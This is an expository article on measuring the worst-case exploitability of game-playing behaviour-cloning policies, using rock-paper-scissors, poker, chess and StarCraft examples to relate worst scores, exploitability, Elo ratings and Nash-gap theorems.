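# Measuring the worst-case exploitability of game-playing imitation policies

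## Games, imitation policies and best responses

An imitation policy is a program that learns to play a game by copying recorded play. Its developers train a model on finished games to predict what the recorded player did in each position, then have it play the actions it predicts. Researchers have built such programs for chess, Go, poker and several video games. An imitation policy can compete with most opponents and still lose heavily to one that exploits its habits. To measure its worst-case exploitability, a tester runs it against each member of a set of opponents and reports its lowest average score. The ideas behind this measurement come from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors illustrates nearly all of them.

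### Zero-sum games and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Chess, Go and two-player poker are also zero-sum under suitable scoring.

A policy, or strategy in game theory, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation a player can observe. A poker player can't see the other hand, so all the deals that differ only in those hidden cards count as one situation, and the policy has to give the same probabilities in all of them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls such a group of deals an information state. A single round of rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is just three probabilities.

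The expected score of policy π against opponent σ, written v(π, σ), is the average result over both players' random choices and any chance events in the game, such as a shuffled deck. *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a player who picks paper two thirds of the time, scissors one third, and rock never. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this player wins 2/3 of the rounds and loses 1/3, for an expected score of +1/3. Against constant paper, the player also scores +1/3, winning the scissors rounds and drawing the rest. Against constant scissors, the player loses the paper rounds and draws the rest, for an expected score of −2/3.

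The best response to a policy is the opponent strategy that scores highest against it. Here it is constant scissors, which scores an average of 2/3 of a point per round. No mixed strategy does better, because its score is a weighted average of the scores for rock, paper and scissors, and an average can't exceed its largest term. An opponent who mixes all three equally scores zero on average, because this player's average scores against rock, paper and scissors (+1/3, +1/3 and −2/3) cancel.

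A game is symmetric if both players have the same options and swapping seats only flips the sign of the score. Chess is not symmetric because White moves first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) makes it symmetric by treating two games, with each player playing White once, as a single contest.

Now suppose one player has to announce a policy and the other gets to pick a best response to it. The most the announcer can secure is the maximum over π of the minimum over σ of v(π, σ). If the opponent has to announce instead, the player gets the minimum over σ of the maximum over π. One might expect the second number to be larger, since it pays to choose last. In finite two-player zero-sum games the two are equal:

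max over π of min over σ of v(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of v(π, σ) = v*

The common number v* is the game value, the expected score when both sides play optimally. In a symmetric game it is zero, because if one player could guarantee more than zero, so could the other, and their scores would not sum to zero.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing policy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also guarantees at least the game value on average against any opponent, so it serves as the benchmark for safe play. An equilibrium policy can differ from a best response to a particular opponent, which maximizes the payoff against that opponent's policy but may do very badly against others. For example, the equal mixture can't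 lose on average, but it also earns nothing on average from the paper-heavy player. Constant scissors earns 2/3 of a point per round against that player but loses every round to constant rock.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to build an imitation policy is behaviour cloning, or BC. The data are recorded games, and the players in them are the demonstrators. The developers cut each game into pairs: what the player could see at a given moment, and what the player then did. A neural network takes the situation as input and outputs a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss:

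L(π) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the recorded action, and the sum runs over the steps of the game. With natural logarithms, giving the recorded action a probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs about 0.69 and 1/100 costs about 4.6. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, liken the procedure to training a language model, with game actions in place of words. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the same objective as maximum likelihood estimation: among the policies the network can represent, pick the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. (The formula in Lei and colleagues lacks the minus sign. Anyone who minimised it as printed would train the policy away from the recorded moves.)

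Suppose the demonstrator played paper twenty times and scissors ten times in thirty recorded rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The loss is −20 log p − 10 log s, where p and s are the clone's probabilities of playing paper and scissors. It is smallest at p = 2/3 and s = 1/3, which is the policy from the example above. The clone that best fits the data therefore still loses an average of 2/3 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

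The loss does not depend on who won, which is useful for many purposes because nobody has to specify a reward. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, does need one, since a program tries actions and training shifts it towards those that earn more reward. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) point out in *Matching Multiple Experts* that specifying a reward often takes domain expertise or many rounds of refinement, and that deciding how to assign reward among several agents is a further problem.

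This argument is weaker for most games, because their rules already supply a reward. The difficulty is that the reward arrives late. A program playing StarCraft II has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it wins or loses. DeepMind therefore first trained *AlphaStar* (2019) to imitate human games, which produced a policy that played better than 84% of active players. It then trained the policy further with reinforcement learning.

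Behaviour cloning is still routinely used for video games. *Cortex* (2026) applies it to the shooter Quake and describes another gaming system, NitroGen, whose training set contains 40,000 hours of internet videos. In these videos, an on-screen overlay shows the player's controller inputs, so NitroGen's developers could use a trained model to extract the actions.

### Who the demonstrators are

A clone's strength depends on whose games it copies, and some researchers make use of this. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess model that predicts human moves at a chosen skill level. The original project trained a separate copy of the network on games from each level, as *Maia-2* (2024) explains. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) uses nine of these chess models, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, and imitation policies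 for ten Go ranks to help estimate how strong an unknown player is.

Most training sets mix strong and weak players, because large collections of games come from public servers where anyone can play. The StarCraft II replays in *StarCraft II* (2017) range from casual players to professionals, with less than one percent at Masters level. Mathieu and colleagues tested the effect of removing weaker games. Ratings on the StarCraft ladder run from roughly 0 to 7000, and their full training set already excluded everyone at or below 3500, which left the top 22% of players. They trained clones on narrower selections and measured the win rate against the strongest built-in bot that plays within the rules. An episode is one player's side of one game.

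| Training data | Episodes | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Players rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players rated above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Above 3500, then further training on wins above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 84% to 65% isn't small. Better demonstrators didn't make up for having about a fortieth of the data. Training on the broad set first and finishing on the best games worked. The team also gave the network each player's rating as an input during training and set that input to its maximum when the clone played, which is another way to learn from weaker games without copying their level of play.

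Plain behaviour cloning has no such input and gives every recorded action equal weight. Lei and colleagues built data sets to study this problem. For Limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, they used seven computer players as demonstrators: two experts, three intermediate players and two novices.

The exploitability of such a mixture is hard to predict from the exploitability of each demonstrator. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors dataset contains equal numbers of rounds from three players, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. Each player loses every round to an opponent who always plays the counter to their move. A clone trained on all three plays each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium policy, so no opponent can beat it on average. Removing the rock player's rounds makes the clone exploitable, because it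 then plays only paper and scissors, each half the time, and an opponent who always plays scissors wins an average of half a point per round.

### Why one ranking is not enough

Ranking the available opponents by strength and testing the clone against the top one works if beating is transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Many games instead have non-transitive cycles, as when paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper.

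The Elo system, familiar from chess, shows what a single ranking loses. It gives each player one number r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Elo predicts the probability of winning from only the difference between the two players' ratings. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, observe that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest for every pair, although paper beats rock every time. They also give a real example from computer Go, involving an older program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network, which judges positions, and one using a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in all of them, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo's predictions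 for these were 41%, 67% and 42%, which gave the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups. More data wouldn't fix this, because Elo can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if the log-odds of winning add up to zero around every loop of three players, and in a cycle all three have the same sign, so they can't add up to zero.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2 as real games with observed cycles, and adds that some games are more cyclic than others. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games generally have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level. The top is narrow among the very worst strategies, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. The team found this shape in all nine games it examined.

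They also prove that Go contains a cycle at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies long. In the proof, players use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then play the rest of the game to reach the result a prearranged table assigns. No human plays this way, as the paper more or less concedes, so the theorem is better evidence that cycles exist than that players will encounter them. Records of human games seem more relevant. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts three-way cycles in games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS, and also finds the spinning-top shape. If the shape is right, a clone of ordinary human players is probably in the wide part, where the result depends a good deal on the opponent.

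A player's overall ranking doesn't always show how it will do against a particular opponent. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play two-player poker, with 20,000 hands per pair. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished eighth. Part of this discrepancy may come from the scoring, because the ranking counts chips and the 65% counts matches. A player can win most of its matches and still lose chips overall if its few losses are very large.

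However, a cycle in a small tournament may be only noise. In the same team's 31,472 games of Werewolf, an eight-player game of bluffing and accusation, the pairwise results contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles each.

### The practical question

Once a cloned policy is frozen, its probabilities stay the same whatever the opponent does. As Timbers and colleagues explain, fixing one side turns the game into a single-agent problem. The policy becomes part of the environment, and the best response is the strategy that earns the most in that environment. In rock-paper-scissors, one can find it by checking three options, but Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, too many to check.

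Bergerault and colleagues show that even a policy copied from experts at a Nash equilibrium can be exploited by an opponent who departs from what those experts did, in particular by steering play into situations that the recordings never reached. The owner of the frozen policy knows whom it copied, and perhaps how often it wins against a few familiar opponents, but can't tell from this how badly some other opponent could beat it.

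## Defining the worst score and relating it to exploitability

Nobody can play a frozen policy against every possible opponent, but a tester can play it against a list. Lei and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI conference, reduce the results to one number that they call the worst score. For a policy π and an opponent set S, it is

WS(S, π) = min over σ in S of v(π, σ)

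The worst score is the policy's lowest expected score against any opponent in S. In the team's experiments, S is the set of demonstrators the clone learned from, so the worst score is the clone's expected score against the demonstrator that does best against it. A real test has to estimate each v(π, σ) from a finite number of games, which adds error, but the definition uses the true expected scores.

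The paper-heavy policy from the earlier rock-paper-scissors example scores +1/3 against constant rock, +1/3 against constant paper and −2/3 against constant scissors. If S contains all three opponents, the policy's mean score is 0 and its worst score is −2/3. The equal mixture, which no opponent can beat on average, also has a mean of 0, so the mean doesn't distinguish the two policies. If the tester leaves out scissors, the paper-heavy policy's mean and worst scores are both +1/3, and it appears strong.

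The worst score guarantees only that the policy earns at least that much on average against anyone who picks a strategy from S, however they pick it. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, study a closely related measure. They imagine an opponent who sees the policy and chooses the most damaging strategy from a restricted set, which they call a "pretty-good response". The policy's score against this opponent is its worst score over that set. If the opponent misjudges the policy, it may choose a less damaging strategy.

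### Exploitability

Exploitability takes the same minimum over every strategy the opponent could play. Davis and colleagues define it as

exploit(π) = v* − min over all σ of v(π, σ)

Exploitability is the amount by which the score of a policy π against a best response falls short of the game value v*. For the paper-heavy policy it is 0 − (−2/3) = 2/3, as Lei, Lee and colleagues calculated in *ELA* (2024), a preprint on the same problem. Exploitability can't be negative, because v* is the most that any policy can guarantee itself. It is zero when π is an equilibrium policy.

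Exploitability depends only on the policy and the game. The worst score also depends on which opponents the tester lists. This is its main weakness, though a restricted list has some advantages. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but a worst score against ordinary club players would probably separate them, since those players may never find the clever line. Davis and colleagues similarly object that exploitability measures how bad the worst case is but not how easily an opponent could find it.

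### Adding opponents

Suppose the tester adds one opponent τ to the set. The new worst score is the smaller of two numbers:

WS(S ∪ {τ}, π) = min( WS(S, π), v(π, τ) )

The smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them, so the new worst score can't exceed the old one. The same argument applies to each further opponent, so enlarging the set can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. In the example, adding scissors to a set of rock and paper lowers the worst score from +1/3 to −2/3, while adding a second copy of rock doesn't change it.

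Two policies' worst scores are comparable only if both policies faced the same opponents. Dropping the opponent a policy scores worst against can raise its published score without any change to the policy. Fixing the list of opponents before scoring guards against this, and *RSD-Poker* (2026), a study of poker policies, does so for its independent opponents.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes the same idea for whole games. When a game is too large to analyse directly, researchers often study a restricted version in which each player may use only strategies from a list. As they add strategies to the lists, the restricted version approaches the full game. A worst score restricts only the opponent to such a list.

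### A lower bound on exploitability

The set of all possible strategies is an enlargement of S. By the argument just given, the minimum over all strategies can't exceed the minimum over S:

min over all σ of v(π, σ) ≤ WS(S, π)

Subtracting both sides from v* reverses the inequality:

exploit(π) ≥ v* − WS(S, π)

The two sides are equal exactly when S contains a best response. In a symmetric game v* is zero, so the bound is the negative of the worst score. A policy with a worst score of −0.4 therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.4, but we can't tell from the worst score whether it is 0.4 or, say, 1.

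The same reasoning applies to trained opponents. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys a family of algorithms that repeatedly train new strategies against existing ones. According to the survey, an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on what a player could gain from an exact one, and better training methods bring the estimate closer to the true figure.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence of how loose the bound is in practice. The study used 43 programs, some deliberately weak, from two tournaments of the early 2000s. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and many of the programs tried to predict the opponent's next move from earlier ones. For each program, the team recorded the most that any member of the set won from it, which is the worst score with the sign flipped. The average was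 316.1 points out of a possible 1,000.

The team then trained eight learning agents against each program and took the best result. The average rose to 420.3. The existing set of 43 varied opponents had therefore found about 75% of the weakness that the trained exploiters found, and between 50% and 100% for most programs, so it missed a good deal even in a game with three moves. The true share may well be lower than 75%, because 420.3 is a lower bound. The learning agents could see at most the last ten rounds, and an exploiter with a longer memory might have won more.

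The bound v* − WS tells us nothing when it is negative, because exploitability is never negative. With only rock and paper in the set, for example, the bound is −1/3. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) has the same problem with its "proxy regret", the most a player could gain by switching to a policy from a limited collection. Every policy in the collection may do worse than the player's current one, so the paper replaces negative values with zero. Zero is a valid bound, but the replacement discards evidence that the collection was too weak.

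### Mixing listed opponents

A tester might hope to get more out of a list by combining its members. Suppose a new opponent draws one of σ₁, …, σₙ at random before each game, with fixed probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and plays that strategy to the end. As with any mixed strategy, the policy's expected score against it is a weighted average:

v(π, mixture) = p₁v(π, σ₁) + … + pₙv(π, σₙ)

Each score on the right is at least WS(S, π), and the probabilities add up to 1, so the average is also at least WS(S, π). A mixture therefore can't hold the policy to a lower score than the worst listed opponent does, and it matches that score only if it gives all its weight to opponents that achieve it. For instance, against an opponent who plays constant rock in half its games and constant scissors in the other half, the paper-heavy policy scores ½(1/3) + ½(−2/3) = −1/6, which is above the −2/3 it scores against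 constant scissors alone.

The proof relies on expected score being linear in the opponent's probabilities. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the same property for games with several players and hidden cards. For games in table form, he defines exploitability using the maximum over pure strategies only, meaning strategies that never randomise. Including every pure strategy in the opponent set would therefore make the worst score exact. Rock-paper-scissors has three pure strategies, so the three-opponent set gives the policy's exploitability exactly.

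The strategy has to be drawn once, before the game starts. An opponent who switches between listed strategies during a game is using a new strategy, which can lower the policy's score more than any of the listed ones. For example, suppose a policy plays two rounds of rock-paper-scissors and always chooses rock, then scissors. Constant paper wins the first round and loses the second, so the policy scores 0. Constant rock ties the first and wins the second, so the policy scores −1. An opponent who plays paper and then rock wins both rounds, so the policy scores −2. A tester who tried only constant paper and constant rock would find a worst score of −1 instead of −2, even though each of the stronger opponent's moves is one that constant paper or constant rock would have made in the same round.

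Mixing does help the policy itself. Suppose a developer has two clones and tosses a coin before each game to decide which one plays. An opponent facing either clone alone could choose the strategy that best exploits it, but against the pair it must choose one strategy without knowing the result of the toss. The worst score of the combination is therefore at least the average of the two clones' worst scores. For example, constant rock and constant paper each have a worst score of −1, while a coin toss between them has a worst score of −1/2. Lei and colleagues prove the matching inequality for exploitability in an appendix to their AAAI paper.

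### Checking the sign

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy's expected score against its own copy is zero. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) gives the symmetry condition as

v(π, σ) = −v(σ, π)

Setting σ equal to π gives v(π, π) = −v(π, π), and the only number equal to its own negative is zero.

The copy is one of the opponents the policy could meet, so a best response must hold the policy's score to zero or less. A positive worst score therefore means that the set of listed opponents lacks a best response. Readers can apply this check to a published score without playing any games. Several of the worst scores that Lei and colleagues report are positive.

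If S contains a demonstrator whom the clone copied perfectly, the worst score can't be above zero, because the clone is playing a copy of itself. A positive worst score over a set of demonstrators means that the clone beats every one of them on average, including the players it learned from, but it gives no positive lower bound on the clone's exploitability.

A worst score of zero or below doesn't prove that the set contains a best response. The tester could force the score down to zero simply by adding a copy of the policy to the list, as the paper-heavy example shows:

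| Opponent set | Mean score | Worst score | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Rock, paper, the policy's own copy | +2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 |

The true exploitability is 2/3 in every row.

### Unequal seats

Zero can be the wrong benchmark when one seat has an advantage. Connect Four is an extreme case. The first player can always win with perfect play, so the game value is +1 for the first player and −1 for the second. A perfect first player has a positive worst score against any set of opponents, even one that contains a best response, so a positive worst score in that seat doesn't show that the set lacks a best response.

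In the second seat, a best response beats every policy, so a worst score above −1 proves that the set of opponents contains no best response. Every policy for the second seat has an exploitability of −1 − (−1) = 0, even one that moves at random, because no policy can guarantee more than −1.

If the tester knows the game value for a seat, they can compare the worst score with it. If the worst score is higher, the set of opponents lacks a best response to the policy. The value is unknown for most large games, but the tester can play the policy against a copy of itself, with the same seating as in the rest of the test. The copy is a possible opponent, so if the policy scores higher against every listed opponent than against its copy, the set lacks a best response.

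Suppose the policy takes the first seat in a fraction q of its games, and let a be the first player's expected score when two copies meet. The policy's expected score against its copy is then

qa − (1 − q)a = (2q − 1)a

When q = 1/2, the policy's score against its copy is zero whatever the advantage, so the simple sign check works again if the policy plays half its games in each seat. Czarnecki and colleagues make chess symmetric in the same way. If the policy instead plays 70% of its games in the first seat and the advantage is 0.2, it scores +0.08 against its copy, and a worst score of +0.05 would prove nothing.

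The tester also has to decide whether to take the minimum over opponents before or after averaging over seats. Suppose the policy scores −0.6 in the first seat and 0 in the second against opponent A, and 0 in the first and −0.4 in the second against opponent B. Averaging over seats first gives −0.3 against A and −0.2 against B, so the worst score is −0.3. Taking the minimum in each seat and then averaging gives −0.5. Both procedures are legitimate, since a single opponent could play like A in the first seat and like B in the second, but −0.5 gives the tighter bound on exploitability. Testers should say which procedure they used when they publish a score.

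### How papers define exploitability

Anyone who compares a worst score with a published exploitability figure has to check what the figure measures, including its sign. A worst score is the policy's own result, so higher is better. Lanctot and colleagues instead report the opponent's winnings, for which lower is better. Timbers and colleagues print a formula that, by their own definitions, is missing a minus sign before its last expression.

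The larger differences arise because many papers measure a pair of policies, one for each player. Each player could gain some amount by switching to a best response while the other keeps its policy, and papers combine the two gains in different ways.

Some papers add the two players' gains. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this sum NashConv, or exploitability when there are two players. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) also uses the sum without halving it. Others use the average, including Timbers and colleagues, Davis and colleagues, *RSD-Poker*, and *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a widely used software library of games. Ganzfried uses the larger of the two gains.

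The Nash gap is also defined inconsistently, even in two papers that share a co-author, Volkan Cevher. Bergerault and colleagues define it as the largest gain available to any one player. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) defines it, for two-player games, as the sum of the players' gains.

The sum is popular because computing it doesn't require knowing the game value. A best response to π₁ earns the second player exploit(π₁) + v₂*, and a best response to π₂ earns the first player exploit(π₂) + v₁*. The two game values are opposites, so they cancel when added, as do the players' current scores, leaving exploit(π₁) + exploit(π₂). Davis and colleagues give this as their reason for averaging over both players in large games.

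Rock-paper-scissors shows how far the three conventions can diverge:

| Pair of policies | Sum of gains | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-heavy policy against its own copy | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Paper-heavy policy against the equal mixture | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Constant rock against constant paper | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle row, averaging makes the paper-heavy policy look half as exploitable as it is, because its partner is not exploitable at all. In the bottom row, constant rock loses every round and could win every round by switching to scissors, a gain of 2, although each policy has an exploitability of only 1 on its own. Ganzfried's main formula gives 2 for this pair, but a footnote in his paper defines the exploitability of a pair as the larger of the two separate exploitabilities, which gives 1.

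For a test of one imitation policy in a symmetric game, the simplest comparison is with the policy paired with a copy of itself. The average gain and the largest gain then both equal the policy's exploitability, so the bound v* − WS applies to them directly. The bound on the sum of the gains is twice as large, 2(v* − WS).

Units also vary. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces earlier experiments, notes that the original papers report either exploitability or NashConv, and that some poker results are in milliblinds per hand (thousandths of the larger compulsory bet). Timbers and colleagues score chess as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The players' scores then add up to 1, and *OpenSpiel* subtracts this constant before halving. A policy scores 0.5 against a copy of itself, so the sign check compares the worst score with 0.5. On this scale,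 the paper-heavy policy would have a worst score of 1/6 and an exploitability of 1/3, which is half its exploitability on the scale from −1 to +1.

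## Why average results and imitation accuracy miss exploitable weaknesses

The usual measures of an imitation policy are its average win rate, its Elo rating and how well it predicts recorded moves. All three are averages, so they give little weight to weaknesses that rarely appeared in the data used to calculate them. But an opponent who finds such a weakness can try to exploit it in every game.

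### What each measure averages over

A policy's mean score is the sum of wⱼ v(π, σⱼ) over the opponents, where wⱼ is the share of games against opponent j and v(π, σⱼ) is the policy's average score in those games. Suppose scores run from −1 to +1 and the policy loses every game to an opponent with share w. Even if it wins all its other games, its mean is (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w. A mean of m therefore rules out such an opponent only if the opponent's share is above (1 − m)/2. For example, a clone with a mean score of +0.6 could lose every game to an opponent it faces in a fifth of its games. An opponent outside the mix has a share of zero, so the mean does not measure how the policy does against it.

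A strong opponent doesn't necessarily find the weakness either. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, A2C, to train a player for Leduc poker, a toy version of the game. It lost an average of 0.72 points per game to a near-equilibrium player. A best response would have won about 2.39 points per game from it, slightly more than a best response wins from a player who acts at random. In Liar's Dice the two figures were much closer, at 0.655 and 0.79. (The paper sets the head-to-head losses beside figures that add up both seats, which makes the contrast look twice as large.)

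Elo ratings have the same problem. To fit a player's rating by maximum likelihood, with the opponents' ratings held fixed, one looks for the rating at which

Σⱼ (actual wins against j − predicted wins against j) = 0

A clone's rating has to match only its total score, so extra wins against one opponent can cancel missing wins against another. Suppose a clone wins 90% of its games against opponent A and 10% against opponent B, both rated 1500. If it plays them equally often, it wins half its games and gets a rating of 1500, the same as a clone that wins half its games against each. If 90% of its games are against A, it wins 82% overall and its rating is about 1763. If 90% are against B, its rating is about 1237. In all three cases the clone is the same, and B beats it in 90% of their games. Timbers and colleagues point out more generally that match results give only a relative ranking, and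 the order can depend on which players are in the pool.

Imitation loss averages over situations instead of opponents. Bergerault and colleagues define the behaviour cloning error as

ε = max over players i of E[ ‖πᵢ(· | s) − πᵢᴱ(· | s)‖₁ ]

Here πᵢ is the clone, πᵢᴱ is the expert it copied, and E averages over the situations s that arise when the experts play one another. The bracketed quantity adds up the absolute differences between the clone's and the expert's action probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 2 if the two never choose the same action.

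Suppose one situation makes up 1 in 10,000 of the experts' decisions and the clone always blunders there. The blunder adds at most 0.0002 to the error and lowers the clone's prediction accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if an opponent can steer every game into that situation, the clone blunders in every game. Testing the clone on recordings held back from training doesn't help much, because those games come from the same players and contain the same situations in roughly the same proportions.

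### The value gap and the Nash gap

Theorists have worked out how much a small imitation error guarantees. The answer depends on which of two gaps one cares about. Write Vᵢ(π) for the expected total reward of player i when everyone follows π, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i. In the notation of Bergerault and colleagues,

ValueGap(π) = max over i of [ Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

NashGap(π) = max over i of [ Vᵢ(best response to π₋ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

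The value gap compares clones playing clones with experts playing experts. The Nash gap measures how much one player could gain by switching from its clone to another policy while the others keep theirs.

Rewards are discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the game, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, neither gap can exceed 2/(1 − γ), or 200 in this example.

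In general, the value gap with n players is at most nε/(1 − γ)², so it goes to zero as the imitation error ε does. But this guarantee is of little use in a zero-sum game, where one player's shortfall is the other's surplus and the gap only measures how far the result has shifted between the seats. If the game is also symmetric and both seats use the same clone, the gap is zero, because any policy scores zero on average against its own copy. For example, the gap is zero when both players always play rock in rock-paper-scissors.

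Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, show exactly what a small value gap leaves out. They write a player's gain from deviating as the sum of three terms:

1. what the deviator earns against the clones, minus what the same deviation earns against the experts
2. what the deviation gains against the experts
3. what the experts earn among themselves, minus what the clones earn among themselves

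If the experts are at an equilibrium, the second term is zero or negative. The third term is at most the value gap. That leaves the first term, which depends on how the clones act in situations that the deviation leads to and that the experts may never have been in.

### A perfect copy with a large Nash gap

Tang and colleagues then construct a game in which the first term is as bad as it can be. Bergerault and colleagues adapt it to discounted rewards. In their version, two players each choose among actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ at every step and receive the same reward. They start in state s₀. If both play a₁, they move onto a lower path where the reward is zero forever. If player 1 plays a₂ while player 2 plays a₁, they move to state s₁. From s₁, player 1 can reach an upper path by playing a₂ again, but only if player 2 plays a₁ there. State s₁ and every state on the upper path give a reward of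 1.

| State | Experts play | Clones play | In the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₁, a₁ | a₁, a₁ | Yes |
| s₁ | a₃, a₃ | a₁, a₁ | Never |
| Lower path | Any fixed choice | Same as the experts | Yes |

The experts always take the lower path from s₀, and the clones take the same actions at every step. The frequencies of all state-action pairs therefore match, and the imitation error and value gap are both zero.

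Now player 1 deviates and plays a₂ in both s₀ and s₁. The clone of player 2 plays a₁ in s₁ and lets player 1 through to the upper path, whereas the expert would have played a₃ and blocked it. The deviator earns nothing at the first step and 1 at every step after that:

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ) − 1

With γ = 0.99, the Nash gap is therefore at least 99, and it grows in proportion to the effective length of the game. In the original version, which has a fixed number of steps H, the gain is H − 2. More data wouldn't help, because the experts never visit s₁.

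This example is weak evidence about exploitation because the players share their reward. When player 1 deviates, the clone of player 2 profits too. The theorem proves that perfect copies of equilibrium players need not be in equilibrium, but not that anyone can hurt them.

### Unvisited states in zero-sum games

Freihaut and colleagues prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that, for any method that learns from recordings alone, there is a zero-sum game in which the resulting policies have a Nash gap (here the sum of the two players' gains from switching to a best response) of at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited recordings. The result holds even if the learner knows how actions lead from one state to the next.

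*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) contains a simpler example with the same lesson. In the first of the game's three states, player 2 alone chooses between a quiet state, where nobody earns anything, and a contested state, which favours player 1 if player 1 plays it well. The expert player 2 always picks the quiet state, so the recordings contain no play from the contested one.

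To put numbers on it, suppose player 1 has two actions in the contested state. The right one earns 1/2 per step and the wrong one costs 1. Imagine two versions of the game, one in which "left" is right and one in which "right" is. The experts' recordings are the same in both, so any learner that sees only recordings has to produce the same policy for both. If it plays left with probability p, it averages 1.5p − 1 per step in the first version and 0.5 − 1.5p in the second. The best it can do for the worse of the two is p = 1/2, which loses 1/4 per step in either. Player 2 can therefore win 1/4 per step from the clone by entering a state where the expert would have taken 1/2 per step from it. (The paper's own proof uses variants of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.)

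Strong chess players know how to refute an unsound gambit, so they don't play it against one another. The refutation is therefore missing from the games used to train a clone of their play.

These results assume that the learner doesn't know the rewards and that the demonstrators play an exact equilibrium. Both assumptions matter a lot for how far the results carry over to real clones.

The theorems limit what anyone can learn from recordings of equilibrium play alone. For most games, a developer isn't restricted to recordings and can keep training the clone with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Almost all human data sets also depart from equilibrium play. They contain mistakes and odd lines, so they cover more situations than equilibrium play would, but the clone also copies the mistakes.

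### Measuring how well the recordings cover the game

Freihaut and colleagues use a concentrability coefficient, C, to measure how much more often an opponent can reach a situation than it appears in the recordings. They consider an opponent that plays a best response to the clone, but seat it against the original expert. For each state, they divide how often this pairing visits it by how often the experts visit it when playing each other. C is the largest of these ratios plus the same figure with the seats swapped, so it is at least 2. If the opponent reaches some state in every game and the experts reach it in one game in a thousand, C is at least about 1,000. If the experts never reach a state that the opponent does, C is infinite.

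For games small enough to list every state, the team proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √( |S| |A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N )

where N is the number of recorded games, |S| the number of states and |A| the larger player's number of actions. Because N is under a square root, a coefficient ten times larger takes a hundred times as many games to offset. The team also ran behaviour cloning in a small constructed game, with up to 100,000 recorded samples. Cloning worked well when the coefficient was at most 2, did worse as the limit rose to 1,000 and 10,000, and failed when it was infinite.

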